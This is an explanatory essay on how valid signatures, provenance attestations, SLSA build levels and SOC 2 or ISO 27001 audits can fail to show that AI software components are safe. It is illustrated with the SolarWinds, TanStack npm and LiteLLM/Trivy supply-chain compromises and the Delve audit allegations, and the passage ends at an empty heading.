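# How signed, certified and audited components can mislead the oversight of AI systems

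## What a signature on an AI component proves

An AI system in use is assembled from separate parts. A company that deploys a chatbot may run model weights from one supplier, software packages from dozens of others, and a set of instructions that a third party wrote for one kind of task. A component is any part that someone can check alone, and the composite is the whole running system, including all its components, settings and connections. Buyers, auditors and regulators can rarely inspect a composite in full, so they rely on documents about its components, such as cryptographic signatures, auditors' certificates and test reports. These documents can all be genuine and accurate even when the composite does harm.

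The best-known example comes from ordinary software. In 2020 the Texas company SolarWinds sent out updates to Orion, its program for managing computer networks, that contained a backdoor, meaning hidden code that lets an outsider into the machine. FireEye, the security firm that discovered the campaign, reported in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that the updates carried SolarWinds' own digital signature and were on its official download site. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, names Russia's foreign intelligence service as the attacker. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders planted a tool on the machines that turn source code into a finished program, and the tool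 inserted the backdoor during that step. They did not change the source code itself. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. The figure of 18,000, often repeated as the number of victims, is the maximum number of customers that downloaded the affected versions. Some of them never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access.

### Hashes, signatures, key certificates and logs

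A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. As *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains, hashes are useful for security because it is very hard to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an input that produces it. Someone who has a hash from a reliable source can therefore use those 64 characters to check a file of several hundred gigabytes.

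The hash has to come from a reliable source, though, and a signature lets people check where it came from. A signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's program computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes.

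A key certificate is a signed statement by an organisation called a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular identity, such as a company or an email address. Traditional signing keys last a long time, and a thief who copies one can sign as the company until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer or an automated training job logs in to prove its identity, receives a key certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and signs the model. The signature and key certificate then go into a transparency log, a public list designed to make it hard to delete or alter old entries unnoticed. A company can watch the log for signatures that someone else has made in its name. If nobody watches, the log helps only afterwards. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that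 detecting a stolen account relies on monitoring.

### Signing a model

A model release is seldom one file. It includes the weights, often in several pieces, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard that covers them together, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the format, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) goes through the steps in more detail:

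1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's directory.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest, in a standard layout.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. After downloading, the user checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it comes from the expected publisher.
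5. The user's program recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the verification fail.

The Coalition prefers signing the whole list of files once to signing each file separately, because separately signed files from different versions can get mixed together. A folder with last month's tokenizer and this month's weights would pass a check of each file's signature.

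The Coalition recommends verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before it loads into memory, since someone could alter the files in between. Repeated checks add delay. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards, takes up to 26 seconds. Their own system hashes on the graphics processor and runs up to 269 times faster than their conventional baseline, so the delay looks like an engineering problem that can probably be solved.

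NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt the format. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA also applies the format to agent skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to perform a kind of task, as described in its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* says the company distributes the signing tool as a technology preview. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model at upload under the uploader's identity. By July 2026, Kaggle's upload library generated signatures and its servers verified them, according to an OpenSSF interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's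 AI working group. Maruseac described automatic checking inside frameworks such as PyTorch, the software that loads and runs models, as still in the future.

What a signature proves depends on who signed and when. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, and it illustrates its "Signed" badge with a catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature therefore covers the files only from the moment NVIDIA published them, and is no evidence of what happened to them between Meta's training run and NVIDIA's catalogue. The Coalition recommends signing as early as possible, with one attestation at the end of training and another at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between.

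### Four documents that arrive together

A signature is often one of several documents attached to a release. An attestation is a signed statement of fact about a component, and a common kind records provenance, meaning where the component came from and which process produced it. A bill of materials lists what the component is made from. A model card gives a model's origin, intended use and test results.

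| Document | What its author asserts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | I endorsed exactly these files | Whether the files were sound when I endorsed them |
| Build provenance attestation | This process made this file from these inputs | Whether the process and the inputs were clean |
| Bill of materials | These are the parts, with details such as version and licence | Whether the list is complete and the parts are safe |
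| Model card | The model has this origin and purpose, and scored this on these tests | Whether the results are right and apply to the system in use |

A component that passes on one document can still fail on another. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a computing cluster that rejected a signed model because of its licence, which the cluster's software had read in the bill of materials. Provenance attestations also vary in strength, and some schemes assign them build levels based on how well the build process resists tampering.

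A publisher can sign any of the other three documents too, and the Coalition encourages it. The signature links the text to an author and makes any later change detectable. The Coalition writes that consumers who have decided to trust the author and have verified the signature "can believe the information contained in the attestation". That belief depends entirely on trusting the author, because verifying the signature does not check whether a benchmark score in an attested model card is correct. If the score turns out to be false, the Coalition's remedy is to trust that author less in future. This is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't help anyone who has already relied on the score.

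The OMS format currently holds one claim per signature file, so a model with a long history may come with tens of these files. Maruseac told OpenSSF that the next major version should gather everything in one file, including evaluation results and statements that one model is a quantised copy of another (a copy with lower-precision weights that runs on cheaper hardware). The initial proposal puts each signature on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. This could remove an unflattering test result, and every remaining signature would still verify.

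### What follows from a valid signature

Let c be a component, A a signer and σ a signature. Let P be a safety property, and let S be the composite that someone builds from components c₁ to cₙ. Then:

Valid(σ, A, c) ⇒ Unchanged(c) ∧ Endorsed(A, c)

Valid(σ, A, c) ⇏ P(c)

P(c₁) ∧ P(c₂) ∧ … ∧ P(cₙ) ⇏ P(S)

A valid signature on a component shows who endorsed it and that it has not changed since it was signed. It does not show that the component is safe. Even if every component is safe, the system built from them may not be.

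A signature proves that the named signer signed a file only if the hash function is sound and that signer alone controls the key or account. Sigstore's stated guarantee is narrower. Under normal operation, a signature shows that the signer logged in with a particular identity at a particular time. It does not guarantee that the person should have had the login, should have signed the file, or signed anything "good".

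A signature doesn't prove that a component is safe, because the signing procedure doesn't check for safety. The program hashes harmful and harmless files in the same way. With conventional software, a suspicious user can at least read the code. Maruseac thinks that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether the model is malicious, and that users find out only by running it. If so, people who rely on models have fewer ways to detect harmful components that have been signed.

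A system can lack a property that all its components have. For example, one program can read customer records but has no network connection, and another can send messages over the internet but has no access to the records. Neither program can send the records outside the company on its own, but if the first passes its output to the second, together they can.

Some properties of the parts do carry over to the whole. If every file in a directory is unchanged, and the manifest lists every file, then the directory is unchanged, and OMS depends on this. But anyone who infers a safety property of the whole from its parts needs a reason to think that this property carries over, and the signatures do not provide one. The Coalition says that whoever integrates a model into an AI system remains responsible for making sure the system meets the required standards.

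### The four gaps

When an AI system does harm even though its signatures, certificates and audits are valid, the cause is at least one of four gaps between what someone checked and what someone relied on.

1. An attacker compromised the signer's process. A dairy seals its bottles, but someone has already contaminated the tank. Every seal is intact.
2. The signed object is not the one running. A garage inspects one car and the owner moves the inspection sticker to another. The missing piece is a binding, a verifiable link between the thing that the inspector checked and the thing in use.
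3. The parts interact. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary household cleaners, and mixing them releases a toxic gas.
4. The claim vouched for is narrower than the claim relied on. A restaurant displays a hygiene certificate, and a guest with a nut allergy takes it to mean that the food is safe to eat.

The boundaries between these gaps are not sharp. The last gap arguably includes the others, since a signer who endorses a file has promised nothing about the build machines, the copy in use or the neighbouring components. Separating them is still useful because each needs a different check.

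The right defence against a signed backdoor depends on how it came to be signed. The Coalition's paper briefly cites the SolarWinds attack as a case of leaked signing keys. That conflicts with SolarWinds' own account and with Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*, which concludes that the attackers probably inserted their code before the signing step. If so, the company signed the backdoor itself as part of its normal routine. Short-lived keys are a good defence against key theft, but they would not have helped here, because the build system would have logged in properly, obtained its key certificate and signed the same bad file.

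A check on the build process would have had a better chance of catching the attack. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), SolarWinds' chief executive told a US Senate committee that code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate" and promised parallel builds. The company now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to break into all three and make the same change in each to avoid detection.

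Retraining a large model to check its hash would be far too expensive, and two runs of the same recipe seldom give identical weights anyway. Users of a signed model therefore depend heavily on the integrity of the original training run. Proponents of signing acknowledge this. When Google announced the first stable version of the signing library, it made its assurance to users conditional on the training infrastructure being uncompromised, and Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that the signer is secure.

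### What signing was built to do

The engineers who built these tools could fairly reply that none of this counts against signing, because it stops tampering and impersonation and speeds up the response to incidents, as they intended.

Impersonation is a problem on model-sharing sites. Maruseac told OpenSSF that several accounts on Hugging Face, the largest such site, offer Llama models. One is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name is not enough to trust a model. A user who checks for Meta's signature would not mistake these versions for Meta's. Tampering also happens, sometimes by insiders. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. If the training jobs had verified signed checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) before resuming, they would have caught any alteration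 by someone without signing rights. Signing also removes much of the need to trust the site that hosts a model, because a site that altered the files could not produce the original publisher's signature for them.

During incident response, a hash already lets an operator search for every copy of a file known to be bad. Maruseac's larger aim is to feed signed provenance records into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software artifacts depend on one another. An operator who has to withdraw a dataset could then find the production models trained on it. Maruseac said this was perhaps a few years away.

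The designers did not promise safety either. The Coalition states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and Sigstore tells users that they need a policy on whom to trust for which software. NVIDIA calls an agent skill "verified" only after cataloging, scanning, evaluating, signing and documenting it, so signing is one of five required steps.

The defenders are therefore right about the mechanism, but their language is sometimes looser than their specifications. NVIDIA's diagram labels a model that passes verification "trusted", which a hurried buyer could easily take to mean "safe". The Coalition goes further and suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". That seems doubtful. A producer can use a signature to disown a model that someone else altered, but if the model fails unaltered, the signature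 is good evidence that it was the producer's.

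## Malicious packages with valid provenance: TanStack, May 2026

A provenance attestation is meant to provide evidence of how software was built, which SolarWinds' signature on its update did not. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published malicious packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, with provenance attestations that were valid and accurate in what they stated. *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), by the software security company Snyk, calls this the first documented case of this kind on npm.

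The packages belonged to TanStack, an open-source project that makes libraries for web applications. One of them has more than 12.7 million downloads a week.

### Six minutes on 11 May

The most direct account is TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley of the project wrote the same day. At about 10:49 UTC an attacker from outside the project proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub, the site that hosts it. GitHub can run automated jobs, called workflows, on such proposals. One of TanStack's workflows ran the attacker's code to measure how the change would affect the size of finished programs. The code left altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse to save time. At 11:31 the attacker emptied and closed the proposal, but the altered cache stayed in place for almost eight hours.

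At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from another contributor, which started the release workflow as usual. The workflow loaded the cache, the attacker's code ran, and npm received the first malicious packages at 19:20:39. A second accepted fix had started another run, and a second batch arrived at 19:26:14. By then the attacker had published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages, 84 in total.

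Anyone who installed one of them also ran a hidden program that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained other npm packages, the program published infected versions of those too, which makes it a worm. Security firms call the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud, after the Shai-Hulud worms that hit npm in September and November 2025. According to Snyk, the security firm StepSecurity attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, the group that compromised a widely used security scanner in March 2026.

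TanStack had no alerts for the attack and learned of it from outsiders. In its summary, TanStack credits Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity with finding the packages within 20 minutes, but its timeline instead lists a detailed report opened by a researcher with the username carlini at about 19:50, 24 minutes after the second batch. Removing the packages took longer because npm does not let a project withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove most of them, and people could still install them in the meantime. On the day of the attack, TanStack did not know how many people had installed them.

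SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts more than 170 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, with 404 malicious versions in total. Snyk's figures for npm are close to this. Three of the organisations affected work on AI:

- The French AI company Mistral (2026) traced the infected versions of its developer packages to one developer's device. The npm versions were available for about three hours, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7*, but did not work, because they referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version did work and stole credentials.
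- Guardrails AI makes a package that developers use to add safety checks to applications built on language models. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* reports, from the project's own advisory, that somebody stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to reach the secrets needed for publishing. The malicious version then downloaded its payload from an internet domain that Snyk lists among the campaign's own.
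- OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware affected two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories held the key certificates with which OpenAI signs its apps, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had signed malicious software with the old ones.

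A malicious package with valid provenance can do damage well beyond the project that published it. In OpenAI's case, it exposed what the company uses to vouch for its own products.

### Why the attestations were valid

TanStack publishes through an npm feature called trusted publishing. The release workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token, and npm accepts packages from it without a stored password. The same token lets the workflow obtain a key certificate from Sigstore and sign the provenance attestation. Any code that can reach the token during a release can therefore publish and sign as TanStack.

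The attacker's code should not have been able to get there from an outsider's proposal. It crossed three trust boundaries on the way:

1. From the proposal into the shared cache. The author of the size-measuring workflow had tried to keep outside code apart and had given that job read-only permissions. GitHub's permission setting did not govern writing to the cache, though, and the job used the same cache as the project's releases.
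2. From the cache into the release build. The release workflow restored the altered files exactly as GitHub had designed it to, and then ran them.
3. From the build to the signing identity. The token was in the memory of the machine that ran the build, where code running in the build could read it.

The attacker's code used the token to send packages directly to npm. The workflow had skipped TanStack's own publishing step because the project's tests had failed. The attestations still correctly named a GitHub-hosted builder, the TanStack/router repository and the release workflow on the main branch. They did not identify which step in that workflow had produced the package.

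The attacker's code ran inside TanStack's publishing workflow, though the workflow's instructions were intact. TanStack's statement that the workflow "was not compromised" is therefore too generous. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) says more accurately that nobody modified it. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* says that in such a case the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build".

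As in the SolarWinds attack, the attackers compromised the signer's process. Users of TanStack's packages had more information than SolarWinds' customers did, because they could verify which workflow a package came from. But that did not show whether the package matched the project's source code, which is what they wanted to know. The malicious packages did not match it.

### Level 2 or Level 3

Many reports said that the malicious packages had reached "SLSA Build Level 3". SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for describing how well a build process resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

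| Build level | Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance that shows how the producer built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | Signed provenance that a hosted build platform generates | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 helps against an attacker who registers a package under a name that a company's programs are likely to pick up by mistake. The attacker can't produce provenance from the company's real repository, so a user who checks for it will reject the package. But Level 2 does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another, or to keep the signing identity away from the code in the build.

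Under SLSA Level 3, a build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, access the platform's secrets (such as the key that signs provenance), or influence the environment of a later build. According to the SLSA project's analysis, the attack violated all three rules. The project concludes that the build platform did not meet Level 3 and that npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. Snyk, by contrast, calls this the first npm worm with valid Level 3 attestations.

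The SLSA project has an obvious interest in saying that the platform never qualified for Level 3, since a framework's defenders could excuse any failure that way. But it is right, because the Level 3 rule names the technique the attacker used, and anyone could have applied the rule before the attack. TanStack notes that the researcher Adnan Khan had documented this kind of cache attack on GitHub in 2024, so there was public evidence two years earlier that builds on GitHub could interfere with each other in the way Level 3 forbids. The confusion may have arisen because projects can reach Level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. A valid signature on an attestation doesn't show which level the build met. An early draft of SLSA 1.0 left users to decide whether to believe a platform's claim to Level 3.

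This attack is a good argument for isolating builds, but a buyer who mistakenly believes that Level 3 failed might reasonably conclude that isolation is not worth the money.

### Which remedies would have worked

One common recommendation is an expected-builder policy, under which a user accepts a package only if its provenance names the right builder, repository and workflow. This catches releases from unofficial pipelines, but it would have let TanStack's malicious packages through, since they came from the official one. Snyk recommends that projects restrict trusted publishing to one workflow and one branch, but this would have let the packages through too, because they came from the workflow and branch that TanStack would have allowed.

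Isolated builds would have stopped the attack. A separate cache for the release build would have kept the attacker's files out. Even if the files had got in another way, they could not have signed as TanStack if the signing identity had been out of the build's reach. Some of this has since happened. GitHub limited which workflows can change shared caches in June 2026, restricting the less trusted ones. It also changed its standard tool for fetching code so that, by default, it refuses outsiders' code in the situations attackers most often exploit. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack switched off its caches altogether and removed the risky workflow trigger. But none of the changes that GitHub lists moves the signing token off the machine that runs the build, so malicious code that arrived another way, such as through an infected dependency, could probably still reach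 it.

Source attestations would have done little to expose the attack. SLSA 1.2 has a Source Track, which records how a change entered a repository, for example whether someone reviewed it and whether branch protections were active, so a user can demand evidence about the source as well as the build. But the attacker's code never entered TanStack's main branch. Both releases started from ordinary fixes that a maintainer had accepted, and truthful source attestations for those fixes would have looked normal.

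Such a check could have helped in one place. The infected packages pulled in extra code from the attacker's own copy of the repository, which GitHub served under the official repository's address. A user who required source attestations for every dependency, including that one, would have had a reason to refuse it, but few organisations can check every dependency this way.

The SLSA project defines a verification summary attestation to reduce the work of checking packages. A trusted verifier examines many attestations about a package, decides whether it meets a policy, and signs one summary, so that users check only the summary. The result depends on what the verifier examined. A verifier that looked only at build provenance would have approved the malicious TanStack packages, and each would have had a valid summary as well as valid provenance.

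Independent rebuilding is more promising because it does not rely on the original build platform. A rebuilder builds the same source code on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. SolarWinds' parallel builds use the same idea, but rebuilders are outside parties. An exact comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that it gives identical output every time, and many are not. In this incident a rough comparison would probably have been enough, since each infected package contained a file of about 2.3 megabytes that was not among its declared contents.

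A comparison that finished at 20:00 would have come too late to protect a developer who installed a package at 19:25. Users can avoid this problem by installing the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, but they then have to trust the rebuilder and wait for it to build each new version.

The easiest remedy is an alert for packages that come from failed runs. Both of TanStack's release runs failed, the first eight seconds after its packages reached npm and the second six seconds after. This was a clear sign that something was wrong, because a successful release should not come from a failed run, but standard tools for checking provenance do not check for it. The SLSA project estimates that an alert could have cut the exposure by hours. That looks too high, because the first run failed at 19:20:47 and the detailed public report came at about 19:50, so an alert would have started the response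 roughly half an hour sooner. It would also have left more than five minutes to stop the second run, which is enough time for an automatic block but rather short for a person to respond.

The alert would also have depended on luck. The runs failed because the attacker's code happened to break TanStack's tests. TanStack acknowledges that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Then there would have been no failed run to report.

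Waiting before installing new releases and scanning their contents can also help, although neither has much to do with provenance. OpenAI was introducing a setting that refuses packages younger than a minimum age, and it says that its newer settings would have prevented the download on the two affected devices, which did not yet have them. Since July 2026, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Waiting works only if somebody inspects the package in the meantime. *TanStack npm Packages Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an automated scanner that flagged one of the releases within minutes, without needing a report from a victim, because it contained heavily disguised code and text patterns typical of credential theft, among other signs. A three-day delay offers much less protection against malware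 that scanners miss.

The second is human approval. TanStack complained that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases. In May 2026, npm introduced an optional feature that holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have prevented fully automatic publication, but it might not have stopped the attack, because a maintainer had just accepted two fixes and may have been expecting new releases. Approval would have helped most if the maintainer had also seen that the runs had failed.

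### What Level 3 would leave open

If GitHub had met Level 3 in May 2026, this attack would have failed. Even so, Level 3 guarantees only that the platform faithfully turned a given source into a package and recorded the process in a form that projects using the platform cannot easily forge. It does not show that the source code is harmless, that its dependencies are sound, or that the build configuration is sensible.

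The SLSA project says that the workflow setting that let the attacker in falls entirely outside its scope. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* names the same setting as the root cause of an earlier attack on Nx, a software development tool, in which attackers stole an npm token without interfering in a build. Anyone with such a token can publish from any computer, so isolating the project's build platform does not stop them. The malicious Guardrails AI release also began with a stolen credential. Provenance checks may still help in these cases if a project's genuine releases always carry provenance, because users can then reject a release that lacks it.

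At Level 2, users trust every developer who can influence the build. Level 3 shifts that trust to the platform and, on GitHub, to whoever controls the shared workflow. Build platforms are complicated, and attackers can compromise them too. A draft SLSA track on build environments would let users verify the platform's core components, such as the system image on which a build runs.

A Level 3 build of the Guardrails AI package would be good evidence that the package matches its source code. A company that installs the package to block harmful outputs also needs to know whether it does so with the company's particular model and settings, and can learn that only by testing the combined system.

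## A certified company and a compromised scanner: LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package maintained by a company of the same name. A program that uses models from several AI suppliers normally needs separate code for each supplier. With LiteLLM, the program sends every request to a single gateway, which forwards it to any of more than 100 models and tracks the cost. The gateway needs access keys for all of those suppliers, which makes it attractive to thieves.

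On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. The company behind LiteLLM said on its website at the time that it was certified under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. Within days, journalists reported allegations of fraud against the firm that had helped the company get certified.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack started with Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. LiteLLM ran it automatically when preparing releases. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, reports that attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the ones that still worked to publish a malicious version of the scanner,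 which stayed available for a little over three hours. They also tampered with the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, redirecting 76 of its 77 version tags (the labels developers use to request a particular release) to malicious code. That code was available for about 12 hours. It stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked the releases after changing them. If so, the badge was accurate because nobody could change the releases any more, but a developer could easily have taken it as proof that nobody had ever changed them. The missing signatures were a better clue. GitHub had signed the original code changes, but the attackers' replacements were unsigned, so anyone who required signed changes would have had a reason to reject them.

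*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses that let the attackers in. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so it could receive a new one without anybody deciding to upgrade. Every step of its release process ran in one shared environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing packages, which Trivy could read but did not need. With the stolen credentials, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code or using its normal release process.

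LiteLLM says only that it believes the incident was linked to Trivy, but the evidence for the link is good. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states as fact that a compromised Trivy dependency exposed the token. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also traces both attacks to one campaign.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the two malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more plausible, because PyPI runs the registry and counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. Reaching that number in 40 minutes would have taken nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, but all versions of LiteLLM together usually get about 1,700. The number of victims is probably far lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

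The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. According to the technology news site TechInformed, a bug in it caused the crash that led to its discovery. FutureSearch, the firm that first reported the problem to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion of the public warning on GitHub, and that the owner's account closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too.

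### Which checks would have helped

Users who had specified which version of LiteLLM to install were safe. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the latest version. It recommends lock files, which record each package's hash as well as its version number, so that the installer rejects any package that doesn't match. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, which used fixed versions. However, the company had not fixed the version of the scanner it ran.

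Provenance would have been more useful here than it was at TanStack two months later. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), by Mozilla.ai, describes the incident as a mismatch between the public source code and the published package. PyPI offers trusted publishing with attestations, but LiteLLM adopted it only after the attack. If all its earlier releases had carried attestations, the two malicious ones would have stood out because they lacked them. That protection depends on running the scanner in a separate job from the publishing step, because a malicious scanner in the same job could have published with valid provenance, as the attacker's code did at TanStack.

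LiteLLM has since begun to separate its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments, which directly addresses that problem. It also now signs its Docker images, though all with the same long-lived key. This is a smaller improvement because the attackers had not replaced the images.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

SOC 2 is a type of examination defined by the AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States. An accountant examines a company's controls, which are its rules and routines for things like who can see customer data and who must approve software changes. The controls may concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also assesses whether they worked over a period, typically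 between three months and a year. The result is an accountant's opinion, and a podcast episode from the Journal of Accountancy (2026) explains why it is not a certification, although companies, including LiteLLM, often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

ISO 27001 is an international standard that requires an organisation to have a working system for identifying its information security risks, deciding what to do about them and checking that it has done so. An independent body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which states what part of the organisation it covers.

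Neither kind of auditor approves individual releases. An auditor might pick 20 software changes from the past year and check that somebody approved each one. The malicious versions of LiteLLM did not exist when the company got its certificates, and they never went through its approval process. A good report is evidence of careful habits, and a buyer can reasonably expect a careful company to publish fewer bad releases. But the report does not contain the hash of any package, so nobody can use it to check the file they are about to install.

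### The allegations against Delve

LiteLLM had prepared for its audits with Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating compliance work. Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. On 19 March, the day of the Trivy compromise but with no known connection to it, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver published a long post accusing the company of misconduct. The post, *Delve*, describes the product as mostly ready-made forms on which customers clicked "save". It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' assessments and test results in advance, in breach of the rules on independence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central claim as fabricated evidence that audit firms then approved without proper checks.

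Delve denies this. According to TechInformed, the company said that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement that Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes. Delve also offered its customers free repeat audits.

Analytics Drift, a technology news site, reported that no regulator or professional body had taken formal action on the allegations by 4 April, and none appears to have ruled on them since.

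The AICPA has acted on a similar problem without blaming any particular vendor. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a risk that some accountants rely too heavily on compliance software and produce identical reports, risk assessments and tests for different clients. The AICPA considers such work a failure to meet its professional standards. It has told peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' audits, that reading one SOC 2 examination file is often not enough. When they see warning signs, they may select about five and compare them, because a copied risk assessment can look normal until someone finds the same text in another client's file.

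On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates with Vanta, a competitor of Delve. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, reports that LiteLLM intended to choose the auditor itself. LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had completed the SOC 2 audit. The notice does not name the auditor or mention ISO 27001.

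### Would a sound audit have prevented the attack?

Whether a fake certificate led to the hack of LiteLLM depends on three separate questions: were the company's certificates genuine, were the audits behind them sound, and would sound audits have stopped the attackers?

A certificate is genuine if the auditor named on it issued it. Delve's defence is mainly that the certificates are genuine in this sense, and no official finding contradicts that in LiteLLM's case. But a licensed auditor can sign a report after doing almost no work, and the report would then be genuine but worth very little. Even if Delve never signed a report, as it says, that does not answer the allegation that the auditors in its network approved whatever they received.

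It is still unknown whether LiteLLM's own audits were sound. DeepDelver's accusations are about how Delve treated its customers in general, and LiteLLM's decision to repeat the work shows only that the company wanted to remove the doubt. The new report is also poor evidence of how well the old release process was audited, because it covers a rebuilt one.

A sound audit would probably not have prevented the attack, though it might have made it less likely. The best argument that it would have helped is that LiteLLM's weaknesses were ordinary. An auditor who looked closely at the release process could have objected to long-lived publishing credentials that every step could read. SOC 2 also has a criterion on managing vendors, so an auditor might have asked how LiteLLM controlled the outside tools it ran.

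SOC 2 does not prescribe how to store publishing credentials, and a careful auditor can check a sample of approvals without looking at how the release process is configured. Trivy would have passed most vendor reviews because it was a widely used scanner from an established security company. An auditor who asked whether LiteLLM scanned its software for vulnerabilities would have correctly recorded that it did.

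The attack also mostly harmed people who had not relied on the certificates. LiteLLM offered its audit reports to customers on its enterprise plan, but the malicious versions reached people who installed the free package from PyPI. Many of them had presumably never asked about SOC 2, and some did not know they used LiteLLM, because another package, such as a framework for building AI agents, had installed it. The company's hosted service and official Docker image were unaffected. Some enterprise customers may well have installed the PyPI package too, but better audit reports would not have helped most people who downloaded it.

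### A certificate for AI agents

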